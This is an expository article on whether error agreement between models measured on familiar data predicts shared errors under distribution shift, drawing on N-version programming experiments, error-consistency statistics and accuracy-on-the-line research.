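# Does agreement between AI models measured on familiar data hold when the data shift?

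## How agreement between models is measured, and what a shift in the data is

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following hand-written rules. People often run several models on one task, with one checking another's work or a group of them voting. How much the extra models help depends on whether they all make the same mistakes. The usual check is to give the models a test with known answers. The test questions tend to resemble the examples the models learned from, but the situations in which a second opinion matters most may not. This raises the question of whether the mistakes two models share on familiar data help predict the mistakes they will share on unfamiliar data.

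### Training data, test data and shifts

Much of the research on this question concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or blood test results, and assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "dog", or "tumour" or "no tumour". To train one, developers collect many inputs with their correct answers, called labels, and adjust the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Statisticians treat these examples as a sample from a *training distribution*, a source that produces inputs and labels with certain frequencies, such as a given share of tabby cats or blurred pictures. Developers keep some examples from the same source out of training and score the finished model on them, which is called the held-out test.

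*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes a good score on a held-out test as a narrow guarantee, which covers only new samples from exactly the same distribution. Inputs from that distribution are *in-distribution* (ID), inputs from a different one are *out-of-distribution* (OOD), and the change from one to the other is a *distribution shift*. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts from real applications, gives two typical examples, a medical model trained on patients from a few hospitals and deployed in others, and an animal recogniser trained on images from one set of wildlife cameras and used with new ones.

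The probability P(x, y) of input x occurring with label y can be factored as P(x)·P(y|x) or as P(y)·P(x|y). Each kind of shift is named for the factor that changes.

In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation of input to label, P(y|x), stays the same. The standard example, given in the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* from Dive into Deep Learning, is a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs that then has to classify cartoons of them. A cartoon cat is still labeled a cat, but it looks different from the training photographs.

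In a *label shift*, the class frequencies, P(y), change, but the inputs within each class keep the same distribution. Diseases are an example, because a disease causes the same symptoms however common it is. Suppose 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people have a certain cough. In a clinic where half the patients are sick, a patient with the cough has an 89% chance of being sick, but in a clinic where only one in twenty is sick, the chance is about 30%. A model trained on patients from the first clinic will therefore over-diagnose in the second.

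In a *concept shift*, the relation between input and label changes. The textbook's example is soft drinks in the United States, where the right word for the same can of cola depends on the speaker's region.

In practice it can be hard to tell which of these has happened. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, says the most common mistake is naming a shift without checking that the supposedly stable part is stable. The textbook describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, none of which had anything to do with the disease. A property that goes with the right answer in the training data but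 not elsewhere is called a *spurious feature*. Two classifiers trained on those samples would presumably also have agreed almost perfectly, and their agreement would have been as uninformative about real patients as their accuracy.

The worst case is an input of a kind that the training data never contained. Zhao gives a short proof that no method can guarantee success on such inputs. Two worlds can match on all the training data but attach opposite labels to everything in the unseen region. Any learner ends up with the same model in both worlds, so on each unseen input that model is wrong in one of them. According to *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), even the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined in such a region. That measure compares P(y|x) before and after the shift, and the region had no data before it. Similarly, two models can give identical answers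 on every ID input and disagree on every OOD input, so ID agreement doesn't guarantee OOD agreement without further assumptions. Any link must come from how people train models and how data change in practice, and only experiments can find it.

### Agreement, shared errors and error consistency

Three quantities go by similar names and are easy to mix up.

*Agreement* is the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, right or wrong. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) writes it as Agr(h, h′) = E[1{h(x) = h′(x)}], the average of a score that is 1 when models h and h′ give the same answer to input x and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't use the label y, which is useful because labels for new data cost much more than raw inputs. A hospital could measure the agreement of two models on its own scans before any doctor had read them. However, agreement doesn't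 distinguish inputs both models got right from inputs both got wrong in the same way.

The *shared error rate* is the share of inputs on which both models are wrong, whether or not they give the same wrong answer. Measuring it requires labels. It is the most important measure for anyone who keeps a second model as a backup, since it shows how often the backup fails along with the original. But it depends heavily on accuracy, because two poor models will share many errors by chance.

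*Error consistency*, or *kappa*, takes the accident out. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between human raters, in order to compare image classifiers with people. It starts from the *overlap*, the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong. If the models have accuracies p1 and p2 and err independently, the overlap they reach by luck is

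chance overlap = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2),

where the first term covers the inputs both get right and the second the inputs both get wrong. Then

kappa = (observed overlap − chance overlap) / (1 − chance overlap).

Kappa is the overlap beyond chance divided by the largest possible overlap beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means that the models are right and wrong on exactly the same inputs. A kappa of 0 means that their errors are *independent*, so knowing that one model erred on an input doesn't help predict whether the other did. A kappa below 0 means that the models err on the same inputs less often than they would by chance.

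Suppose two models are each 90% accurate on the same 1,000 images, so each makes 100 errors. If their errors are independent, the second model should also be wrong on about a tenth of the images the first gets wrong, or 10 images. If both are wrong on 40 images, they share four times as many errors as expected by chance.

| Of 1,000 images | Independent errors | 40 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 840 |
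| Exactly one right | 180 | 120 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 40 |
| Observed overlap | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Chance overlap | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.33 |
| Agreement | 0.81 to 0.82 | 0.84 to 0.88 |

Agreement is a range because it depends on whether the models gave the same answer when both were wrong. It is 0.84 if their answers differ on all 40 of those examples and 0.88 if they match on all 40. With only two classes, models that are both wrong must give the same answer, so agreement equals overlap.

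Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa for two equally accurate models as the proportion of outcomes that the second would have to copy from the first, drawing the rest at random, to produce the observed overlap. In the example, where kappa is 0.33, the second model would copy a third of the first model's 100 errors, giving 33 shared errors. It would err at its usual 10% rate on the other 67, adding about 7, for a total of 40.

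The measure has traps, though, and some of them matter a good deal when the data shift.

One limitation of kappa is that its maximum depends on how close the two models' accuracies are. Suppose one model is 95% accurate and the other 75%. Even if the better model errs only where the worse one does, kappa cannot rise above about 0.27. If only one model makes errors, kappa is 0, and if neither does, the formula divides by zero. So when a shift hurts one model much more than the other, kappa may fall simply because the accuracies have moved apart, which can be mistaken for the models' errors becoming more independent.

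Estimates of kappa are also noisy. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of models with a true kappa of 0.5 and found that the 95% interval for the estimate was about 0.2 wide with 400 inputs, and wider for models with very high or very low accuracy. In the example above, which uses 1,000 images, a standard approximation gives an interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.43. A difference of 0.1 between ID and OOD kappa on a few hundred inputs may therefore be only noise.

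Kappa is computed only from whether each answer is right or wrong, so two models that give different wrong answers to the same question count as overlapping, a limitation that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. This hardly matters for a backup system, because both models have failed. It matters a lot for a vote, because two models that give the same wrong answer outvote a third that is right, while different wrong answers at least show that the models disagree. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore look only at the questions both models get wrong and measure how often their wrong answers match. If a question has three wrong options, choosing among them at random would produce a match a third of the time.

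### The probit scale

Researchers studying shifts typically plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on one axis and OOD accuracy on the other. Plain percentages make awkward axes because they stop at 0 and 100. Going from 50% to 55% accuracy removes a tenth of a model's errors, while going from 90% to 95% removes half, but both steps look the same size on a plain axis.

The *probit scale* stretches the ends of the accuracy range. It replaces each accuracy with the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28, 95% becomes 1.64 and 99% becomes 2.33. The step from 50% to 55% becomes about 0.13, and the step from 90% to 95% about 0.36. Miller and colleagues use the scale because a quantity with a minimum and a maximum can follow a straight line only over a limited range, and they report that their lines fit substantially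 better with it. Baek and colleagues apply the same scale to agreement.

Suppose the line on such a plot shows that a shift lowers every model's probit value by 0.5. A model at 70% ID (a probit value of 0.52) then drops to about 51%, one at 95% to about 87%, and one at 99% to about 97%. The drop is the same on the probit scale, but the three models lose 19, 8 and 2 percentage points.

### Why people lean on independence

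Unreliable models can form a reliable system if they fail independently. If one model fails on one input in ten and a second fails independently at the same rate, both fail on one input in a hundred, and a third such model lowers this to one in a thousand. Multiplying failure rates this way gives badly wrong results when the failures are not independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which deals with systems of several AI agents, advises practitioners not to multiply reliabilities across components that share a model. Its measurements include an association between failures as high as 0.92. If two components each fail one time in ten and their failures correlate that strongly, they fail together about 9% of the time instead of 1%, so the second component adds almost no reliability.

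Averaging forecasts also relies on the assumption that errors are independent. When three forecasters make independent errors, their average typically has about 58% of the error of a single forecaster. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three developers. At that correlation, the average still has about 92% of a single model's error.

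Agreement between AI models also matters because people find it harder to spot models' mistakes as the models improve, and Goel and colleagues expect people to defer more to other models that grade outputs and label training data. Kim and colleagues note that a large literature assumes, openly or not, that a different model makes a better check than the same one used again. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software that generative models write, defend and test, argues that different vendor labels are weak evidence of independence, partly because vendors train on overlapping public text. It recommends measuring independence, and measuring it again whenever a model is updated. A measurement can also go out of date when the inputs change, even if both models stay the same.

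So there are two things one might hope to carry from familiar data to new data, and they can fail separately.

The first is the number, and it matters which number is used. In the earlier example, two models each had 90% accuracy and a kappa of 0.33. If a shift lowered both accuracies to 70% and kappa stayed at 0.33, the share of cases that both models get wrong would rise from 4% to 16%. Tracking kappa alone would show no change, even though the backup would now fail alongside the first model four times as often.

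The second is the conclusion that the models are independent. Whether they are depends on the pictures as well as the models. Suppose two models each err on 10% of daylight photographs, independently, so that kappa is 0 and both err on 1%. Then the cameras start running at night too, so that half the pictures are dark, and each model errs on half of those, again independently of the other. Overall accuracy falls to 70%. An engineer who knew this and still assumed independence would expect both models to err on 9% of pictures. They actually both err on 13%, and kappa rises to 0.19, because both models err more often on the same half of the pictures.

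## Twenty-seven programs written independently to one specification

Engineers worried about shared mistakes long before there were many machine-learning models. From the late 1970s, some hoped to make software safe enough for aircraft and nuclear reactors through *N-version programming*, in which several people or teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. The system runs every version on each input and takes the majority's answer. The idea came from hardware, where a spare part takes over when the original wears out. A copy of a program has the same bugs as the original, so a software spare has to be a different program.

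John Knight and Nancy Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) lists systems that already used a simple form of multi-version programming. The Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways did the same for signals around Gothenburg. The case for such designs assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently. Knight and Leveson suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on hard problems even when they work apart, and designed an experiment to find out.

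### One million tests

The programmers were students in graduate and final-year computer science classes, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads a set of radar points, checks fifteen mostly geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to remove ambiguities exposed by an earlier experiment.

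Every student received fifteen worked examples for debugging. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that testing wouldn't remove the same bugs from all of them. Many bugs could still go undetected, since a program that fails 7 times in 10,000 has about an 87% chance of passing 200 random tests.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted a program as failing on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the 28th program's.

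The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and even the worst, with 9,656 failures, was right on 99%. The average was about 700 failures per million inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, about 126 shared failures would have been expected, roughly a tenth of the actual number. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% level.

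Some pairs failed together much more often than the total suggests. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of those and 613 others. By chance, they would have shared less than one failure. Their kappa is about 0.51, the highest possible for two programs with those error rates. Other pairs looked nearly independent. The program with the most failures shared 15 of them with another Virginia program, when about 11 would be expected by chance.

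The bugs help explain this. Knight and Leveson found 45, about half of them in more than one program. One condition requires checking whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do from the angle at one of the points. The points are on a line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This bug made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, but the first failed whenever the second did. Knight and Leveson attributed the bug to the programmers' weak grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear. They suggested that some parts of any problem may be harder than others and lead different people to make mistakes in the same places.

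Voting still helped, but much less than the theory predicted. In Knight and Leveson's later summary, a single program failed on 0.0007 of inputs on average and a majority vote of three failed on 0.00004, about 17 times fewer. If the programs had failed independently, the three-program figure would have been near 0.000001.

### The dispute

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped devise N-version programming, and from his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that a class assignment with no enforced development method was not real N-version programming, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the bugs. They also pointed to their own experiment, with six programs in six languages. Its programmers removed 82 bugs before acceptance, and only one pair of those was identical.

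Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). Their best point was that the UCLA team had counted bugs, whereas independence concerns failures. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different bugs, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code, as happened in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The UCLA team had published neither failure rates nor a statistical test of independence, so its results could not contradict theirs. As for quality, Knight and Leveson's programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published rates.

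Joseph objected that a voting system gives a wrong output only when a majority make similar errors, so programs that fail in different ways should not count as a joint failure. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which gives no answer when one is due has also failed. This is the difference between a shared error and a shared wrong answer, and which one matters depends on whether the system can stop safely. The A310's flap control could, because a disagreement disconnected it and the crew had backup procedures, but flight controls that must keep working cannot.

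A later NASA-led study with four universities, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, tested 20 new programs and also rejected independence. Kelly was in the group that ran it. The critics' idea that a stricter process would remove shared failures remained a conjecture. However, Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence failed for their one problem, and their programs were short and their programmers mostly inexperienced.

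### Why programs written apart fail together

Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) offered an explanation before the experiment appeared in print. It considers a large population of programmers who might write the program and defines θ(x) as the share of them whose programs would fail on input x. Eckhardt and Lee call θ the intensity of coincident errors. Later writers, including Littlewood, Popov and Strigini in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), call it the *difficulty function*, because a high θ means that many programmers would get that input wrong.

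Now pick two programmers at random. On any given input x their programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². The shared error rate is the average of this over all the inputs the system meets, and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

shared error rate = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The term (mean of θ)² is the product of the two error rates. Unless every input is equally hard, the variance is positive, and programs written with no contact will still fail together more often than independence predicts. One program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes the other program more likely to fail too. The night-time cameras in the previous section were an example, with dark pictures as the hard inputs.

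The effect grows with the number of versions. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a program fails on average on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of the population of programs to fail. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take 5 versions if failures were independent, but takes 17 under their model. If more than half of the population fails on some inputs, adding versions makes the vote worse on those inputs, because a larger vote is more likely to have a wrong majority.

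The equation describes the average over all the pairs of programs that might have been written. A particular pair can do better, and may even fail on entirely different inputs. This fits Knight and Leveson's data, where some pairs failed on nearly the same inputs and others failed together about as often as chance would predict.

The model also gives kappa a simple form. Suppose both programs have the same error rate m, which is then the mean of θ. They are both wrong more often than chance predicts by the variance of θ. Since each program's total number of errors is fixed, they are also both right more often by the same amount. The overlap therefore exceeds the chance overlap by twice the variance. The largest possible excess is one minus the chance overlap, which equals 2m(1 − m). Dividing one by the other gives

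kappa = variance of θ / (m(1 − m)).

### The same programs on a different mix of inputs

Both m and the variance are averages over the inputs the system meets, so they change when the inputs change, even if the programs stay the same. Suppose there are only two kinds of input. One program in a thousand fails on an easy input (θ = 0.001), and half of all programs fail on a hard one (θ = 0.5). The table shows what happens to one pair of programs as hard inputs become more common.

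| Share of hard inputs | Error rate of each program | Shared error rate | Shared error rate if independent | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 1.25% | 0.07% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 0.33 |
| 100% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 |

A developer who tests only on easy inputs will correctly find that the programs fail independently on those inputs. If 5% of the inputs in real use are hard, both programs fail on the same input 12,500 times as often as in the test, and about 19 times as often as they would if they failed independently at their new error rates. When one fails, the other fails 48% of the time.

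When the share of hard inputs rises from 5% to 50%, the two programs fail together ten times as often. Some measures nevertheless appear to improve, as kappa falls from 0.47 to 0.33 and shared errors fall from 19 times to twice the rate expected under independence. When all inputs are hard, the programs are independent again, and both are wrong a quarter of the time.

Adding a third program and taking a majority vote barely helps this system. When 5% of inputs are hard, the vote fails about 2.5% of the time, compared with 2.6% for a single program, because a majority of three is wrong on a hard input as often as one program is. If the programs failed independently, the vote would fail 0.2% of the time.

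So the measured dependence reflects both the programs and the mix of inputs. Knight and Leveson counted each random input as an unusual event on the radar, since most real scans repeat the one before. They estimated that a system that runs once a second and meets an unusual event every ten minutes would take about twenty years to see a million of them. Suppose the programs never fail on the 599 routine scans in between. Over all scans, each program's failure rate and the rate of joint failures would fall by a factor of 600, but the joint failure rate predicted under independence would fall by a factor of 600 × 600. The same 1,255 joint failures would then be about 6,000 times the number predicted under independence, instead of ten times. Kappa would hardly change, because with errors this rare it is close to the share of one program's failures that the other repeats.

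Someone who knew θ for every input could work out the shared errors for any new mix of inputs. Littlewood and colleagues point out that nobody is likely to know it, since estimating θ for even one input takes many independently written programs. θ also depends on how people build the programs. The alternative is to measure joint failures directly, but this is infeasible for the most safety-critical systems. By Littlewood and colleagues' figures, 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands requires about 4,600 demands without a failure. The target for catastrophic failures in airliners is about one in a billion flight hours, which by the same reasoning would require about 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify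 assuming independence at that level of reliability.

### Versions built by different methods

So far every program has come from one population, with one difficulty function. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop that restriction. Teams that use different languages, tools or ways of testing may find different inputs hard. If method A has difficulty function θA and method B has θB, a pair with one program from each has

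shared error rate = (mean of θA)·(mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB.

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose the earlier numbers hold, except that each method has its own hard 5% of inputs, with no overlap. Each program still errs on 2.6% of inputs, but both err on only 0.005%, about one-thirteenth of what independence predicts. If the inputs then change so that another 5% are hard for both methods, shared errors rise to 1.26% of inputs, nearly 250 times as many, and kappa rises from −0.02 to 0.21. The methods were complementary on the original inputs, but that is no evidence that they would be complementary on inputs neither team had met.

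Experiments are needed to show whether different methods produce different difficulty functions. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, systems in which a language model writes, runs and corrects code. It combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, 27 of those 48 never failed, but 429 inputs made two or more programs fail, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. That ratio of 3.7 is lower than the tenfold excess in 1986 largely because one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for most of the expected 115. Among programs written in the same language, the ratio ranged from 17 to 155.

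Changing the programming language did little to prevent shared failures. Among the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where each program failed at least once, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 81. Many agents made the same geometry mistake. To find the smallest circle around three points, they computed the circle through all three, which is too big when the triangle has an obtuse angle. Ron and colleagues count overlapping training text among the things their programs had in common, so a new language or agent system may amount to much less than a new method in Littlewood and Miller's sense.

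Ron and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about voting, because groups of three programs averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for single programs. Most of that gain came from outvoting the one very bad program, which accounts for 218 of the 387. Voting helped much less with the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

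## Accuracy on the line: hundreds of classifiers on reproduced and altered test sets

Knight and Leveson had to recruit 27 students to get 27 programs for one task. By the late 2010s, researchers could download dozens of image classifiers that different groups had built for the same task and run them all on the same pictures. They first studied how each classifier's accuracy changes when the pictures change, which is a simpler question than Knight and Leveson's. Accuracy changed in a surprisingly regular way, and one possible explanation is that the classifiers make mostly the same mistakes.

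### Remaking two test sets

CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny colour pictures, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. ImageNet has over a million photographs in a thousand classes. Researchers had tuned classifiers against the same test pictures for almost ten years, which raised the worry that the rising scores applied only to those pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building new test sets with the original procedures. They took CIFAR-10 pictures from the same larger collection as the originals, and ImageNet pictures from the photo site Flickr, uploaded in about the same years. They also reused the original labelling instructions. Two of the researchers labelled the CIFAR-10 pictures, as students had done for the original, and paid online workers sorted the ImageNet photographs.

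Every classifier scored lower on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet classifier fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking hardly changed, though. Of the fifteen classifiers that Recht and colleagues list as examples, none moved more than three places. New accuracy was close to a straight-line function of old accuracy:

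CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Both slopes are above 1, so better classifiers lost less accuracy. If tuning to the old test pictures had caused the drop, the newest and most heavily tuned classifiers should have lost the most.

Recht and colleagues mainly suspected that the new pictures were slightly harder. They knew what share of the workers had picked each candidate ImageNet photograph as an example of its class, and they used this to build three test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels. On the set whose pictures workers picked about as often as the original ones, average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original. It was 3.2 points below on the set whose pictures at least 70% of workers had picked, and 2.1 points above on the set of most-picked pictures. The choice of pictures therefore mattered about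 as much as all the progress among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. The classifiers followed a straight line on all three sets.

Recht and colleagues also sketched how a change in difficulty could produce a line. Suppose every picture has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of skill minus difficulty. If the difficulties in a test set also follow a bell curve, then

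probit accuracy = (skill − average difficulty) / √(variance of difficulty + 1).

In Recht and colleagues' model, a new test set changes the average and variance of image difficulty. This multiplies every classifier's probit accuracy by the same number and adds the same constant, so the points stay on a line. The model resembles Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function, except that some classifiers are better than others. Recht and colleagues stressed that the model was an illustration and not the true explanation.

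### Three thousand models and many more shifts

Remade test sets are a mild kind of shift, and most of the classifiers in that experiment were convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small learned filters. Miller and colleagues tested whether the lines would still appear with bigger changes and a wider range of models. They trained about 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations. The models included convolutional networks, transformers and several older methods that aren't neural networks, such as logistic regression, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a picture by finding the most similar training pictures.

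On the probit scale, OOD accuracy was a linear function of ID accuracy, a result they named *accuracy on the line*. The table shows how well a line fit the results for some of their shifts. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

| Task | What changed | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Remade test set (CIFAR-10.1) | 1,060 | 0.995 |
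| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, pictures taken from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | Remade test set (ImageNetV2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst-scoring world region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Poses of rendered objects | Different background textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras, pre-trained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

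In the satellite task, a model identifies how a piece of land is used, such as for a shopping mall or a road bridge. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the OOD images from 2016 to 2018. The model is scored on the region where it does worst, usually Africa. In the pose task, a model estimates the position and rotation of a household object in a computer-generated picture. In the wildlife task, it identifies the animal in a photograph from an automatic camera, and the OOD photographs come from 48 cameras that took none of the training photographs.

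Miller and colleagues also changed the networks' settings, tested them after every pass through the training data, and trained them on as little as 2% of the pictures. On CIFAR-10, these changes moved a model along the line but not off it. A logistic regression on raw pixels and a modern network lay on the same line, though far apart.

Training on other data could move models off the line. Networks trained only on ImageNet and tested on CIFAR-10 without further training followed a separate line, on which they lost less accuracy under the shift. But when Miller and colleagues trained such networks further on CIFAR-10, the networks returned to the usual line. In the wildlife task, pre-trained networks had their own line even after further training.

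Miller and colleagues also found cases where models' accuracy on familiar and shifted data did not follow a clear line. These included tissue slides from a new hospital, in which models had to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, an earlier version of the wildlife data, and some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 pictures. Adding random noise to every pixel, one of the simplest distortions, produced one of the weakest linear relationships.

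Researchers have since begun correcting for the general link between ID and OOD performance. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), a study of language models, calls this link a trivial source of correlation, citing work from 2023. It first subtracts the OOD performance predicted from ID performance, then tests whether results on one OOD test set carry over to another.

### Why a shift might treat every model alike

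Miller and colleagues proposed a simplified setting in which the line can be proved. It has two equally common classes, and each input is a list of *d* numbers, such as pixel values. Inputs from one class scatter around a centre μ, and inputs from the other scatter around the opposite point, −μ. The scatter follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, so each class forms a round cloud.

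A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a class by the sign of the total. Write θ for its list of weights, scaled to length 1. The classifier sees the two centres at a distance θ·μ on either side of zero, with noise of size σ, so

ID probit accuracy = θ·μ / σ.

Now the data shift. The centre μ is multiplied by a number α and moves a distance β in a random direction Δ, and the spread σ is multiplied by γ. Putting the new centre and spread into the same formula gives

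OOD probit accuracy = (α/γ) × ID probit accuracy + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ.

The first term applies the same multiplication to every classifier, which gives a line of slope α/γ. The second term differs between classifiers and could scatter them around the line. But in a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction fixed in advance, so θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d. With 100,000 numbers per input, that is about 0.003, too small to see on a plot. If α/γ is 0.7, as in Miller and colleagues' simulation, a classifier with 95% ID accuracy drops to about 87% and one with 80% drops to about 72%. Nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line in the simulation, although the proof covers only linear classifiers.

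The proof requires the shift direction Δ to be independent of the classifiers. An adversary who knows their weights can violate this assumption by choosing a direction that hurts some classifiers much more than others. Pre-training on data related to the new inputs may also violate it by helping some models and not others.

The linear trend also depends on the clouds keeping their shape. This shape is described by the *covariance*, which records how widely the inputs spread in each direction and how the numbers vary together. Real data spread much more in some directions than in others, but the trend still holds if the shift stretches every direction by the same factor. Suppose classifier A relies on a feature whose class centres are at +2 and −2 with a standard deviation of 2, and classifier B on one with centres at +0.5 and −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Both have a probit accuracy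 of 1, or 84%. If the shift multiplies both spreads by 1.5, both classifiers fall to 75%. If it instead adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each feature, A falls only to 81% while B falls to 67%, a gap of 14 points between two models with the same accuracy on ID data.

To test this, Miller and colleagues compared noise added equally to all pixels, which changes the shape of the data, with noise that has the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 pictures. The R² was 0.44 with equal noise and 0.93 with matched noise. That is good evidence that covariance matters for this kind of distortion. It doesn't explain why fog or a change of picture source still gives a close linear fit, and Miller and colleagues left open which real shifts give one.

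### Similar mistakes as the cause

A different explanation starts from the errors that models share, which Recht and colleagues had noticed among the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Mania, Miller and colleagues measured how similar the errors were for 66 of the ImageNet classifiers (2,145 pairs) in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.6.

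All 66 classifiers were wrong on 4.7% of the pictures and right on another 27.8%. If their errors were independent, they would all have been wrong on almost no picture. Mania and colleagues considered a simple explanation, that some pictures are easy for every model and errors on the rest are independent, but the models' errors were related on the harder pictures too.

CIFAR-10 gave a similar result. Twenty networks from an automated search for good designs averaged 96.8% accuracy and 97.5% overlap. That overlap is only 3.7 points above the 93.8% expected by chance, but networks this accurate have little room to differ, so kappa is again about 0.6.

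*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) argues that this similarity produces the line. It measures similarity by the *dominance probability*, the share of inputs on which the weaker of two models is right and the stronger one is wrong. Among the 66 ImageNet classifiers, this was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs.

Take the extreme case, in which it never is, and three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. The pictures then fall into four groups:

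- 60% that all three models get right
- 10% that only the two better models get right
- 10% that only the best model gets right
- 20% that all three get wrong

The middle model's lead over the weakest equals the size of the second group, and the best model's lead over the middle one equals the size of the third. If a shift makes both groups grow or shrink by the same factor, the leads keep their proportions and the three models stay on a line. The other two groups can change by any amount, since they raise or lower all three accuracies together, so accuracy can fall a long way while the models stay on a line.

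The argument therefore depends on the models being similar and on the shift not changing the middle groups too unevenly. Mania and Sra give an example of each condition failing alone. When the models are similar but the shift is uneven, so that the second group grows to 40% and the third disappears, accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% can become 50%, 90% and 90%. When the models err independently, even a shift no larger than the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 can turn the same accuracies into 65%, 57% and 83%, making the middle model the worst. For models in strict order, a shift of that size can put the middle model at most 5.5 points off the line through the other two.

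Their account could also explain a known exception. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, did better on ImageNetV2 than the line predicted. Mania and Sra guessed that CLIP makes different mistakes from the other models, but left testing this to later work. They couldn't say why the other models are so similar, but suggested that the training data or the kinds of model might be the reason.

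### Equal accuracy, different errors

An accuracy line lets someone predict each model's error rate after a shift, but not how many errors two models will share. Two models that are each 70% accurate on shifted data appear at the same height on the plot whether they are both wrong on 30% of the inputs, on 9% (as expected if they err independently), or on none.

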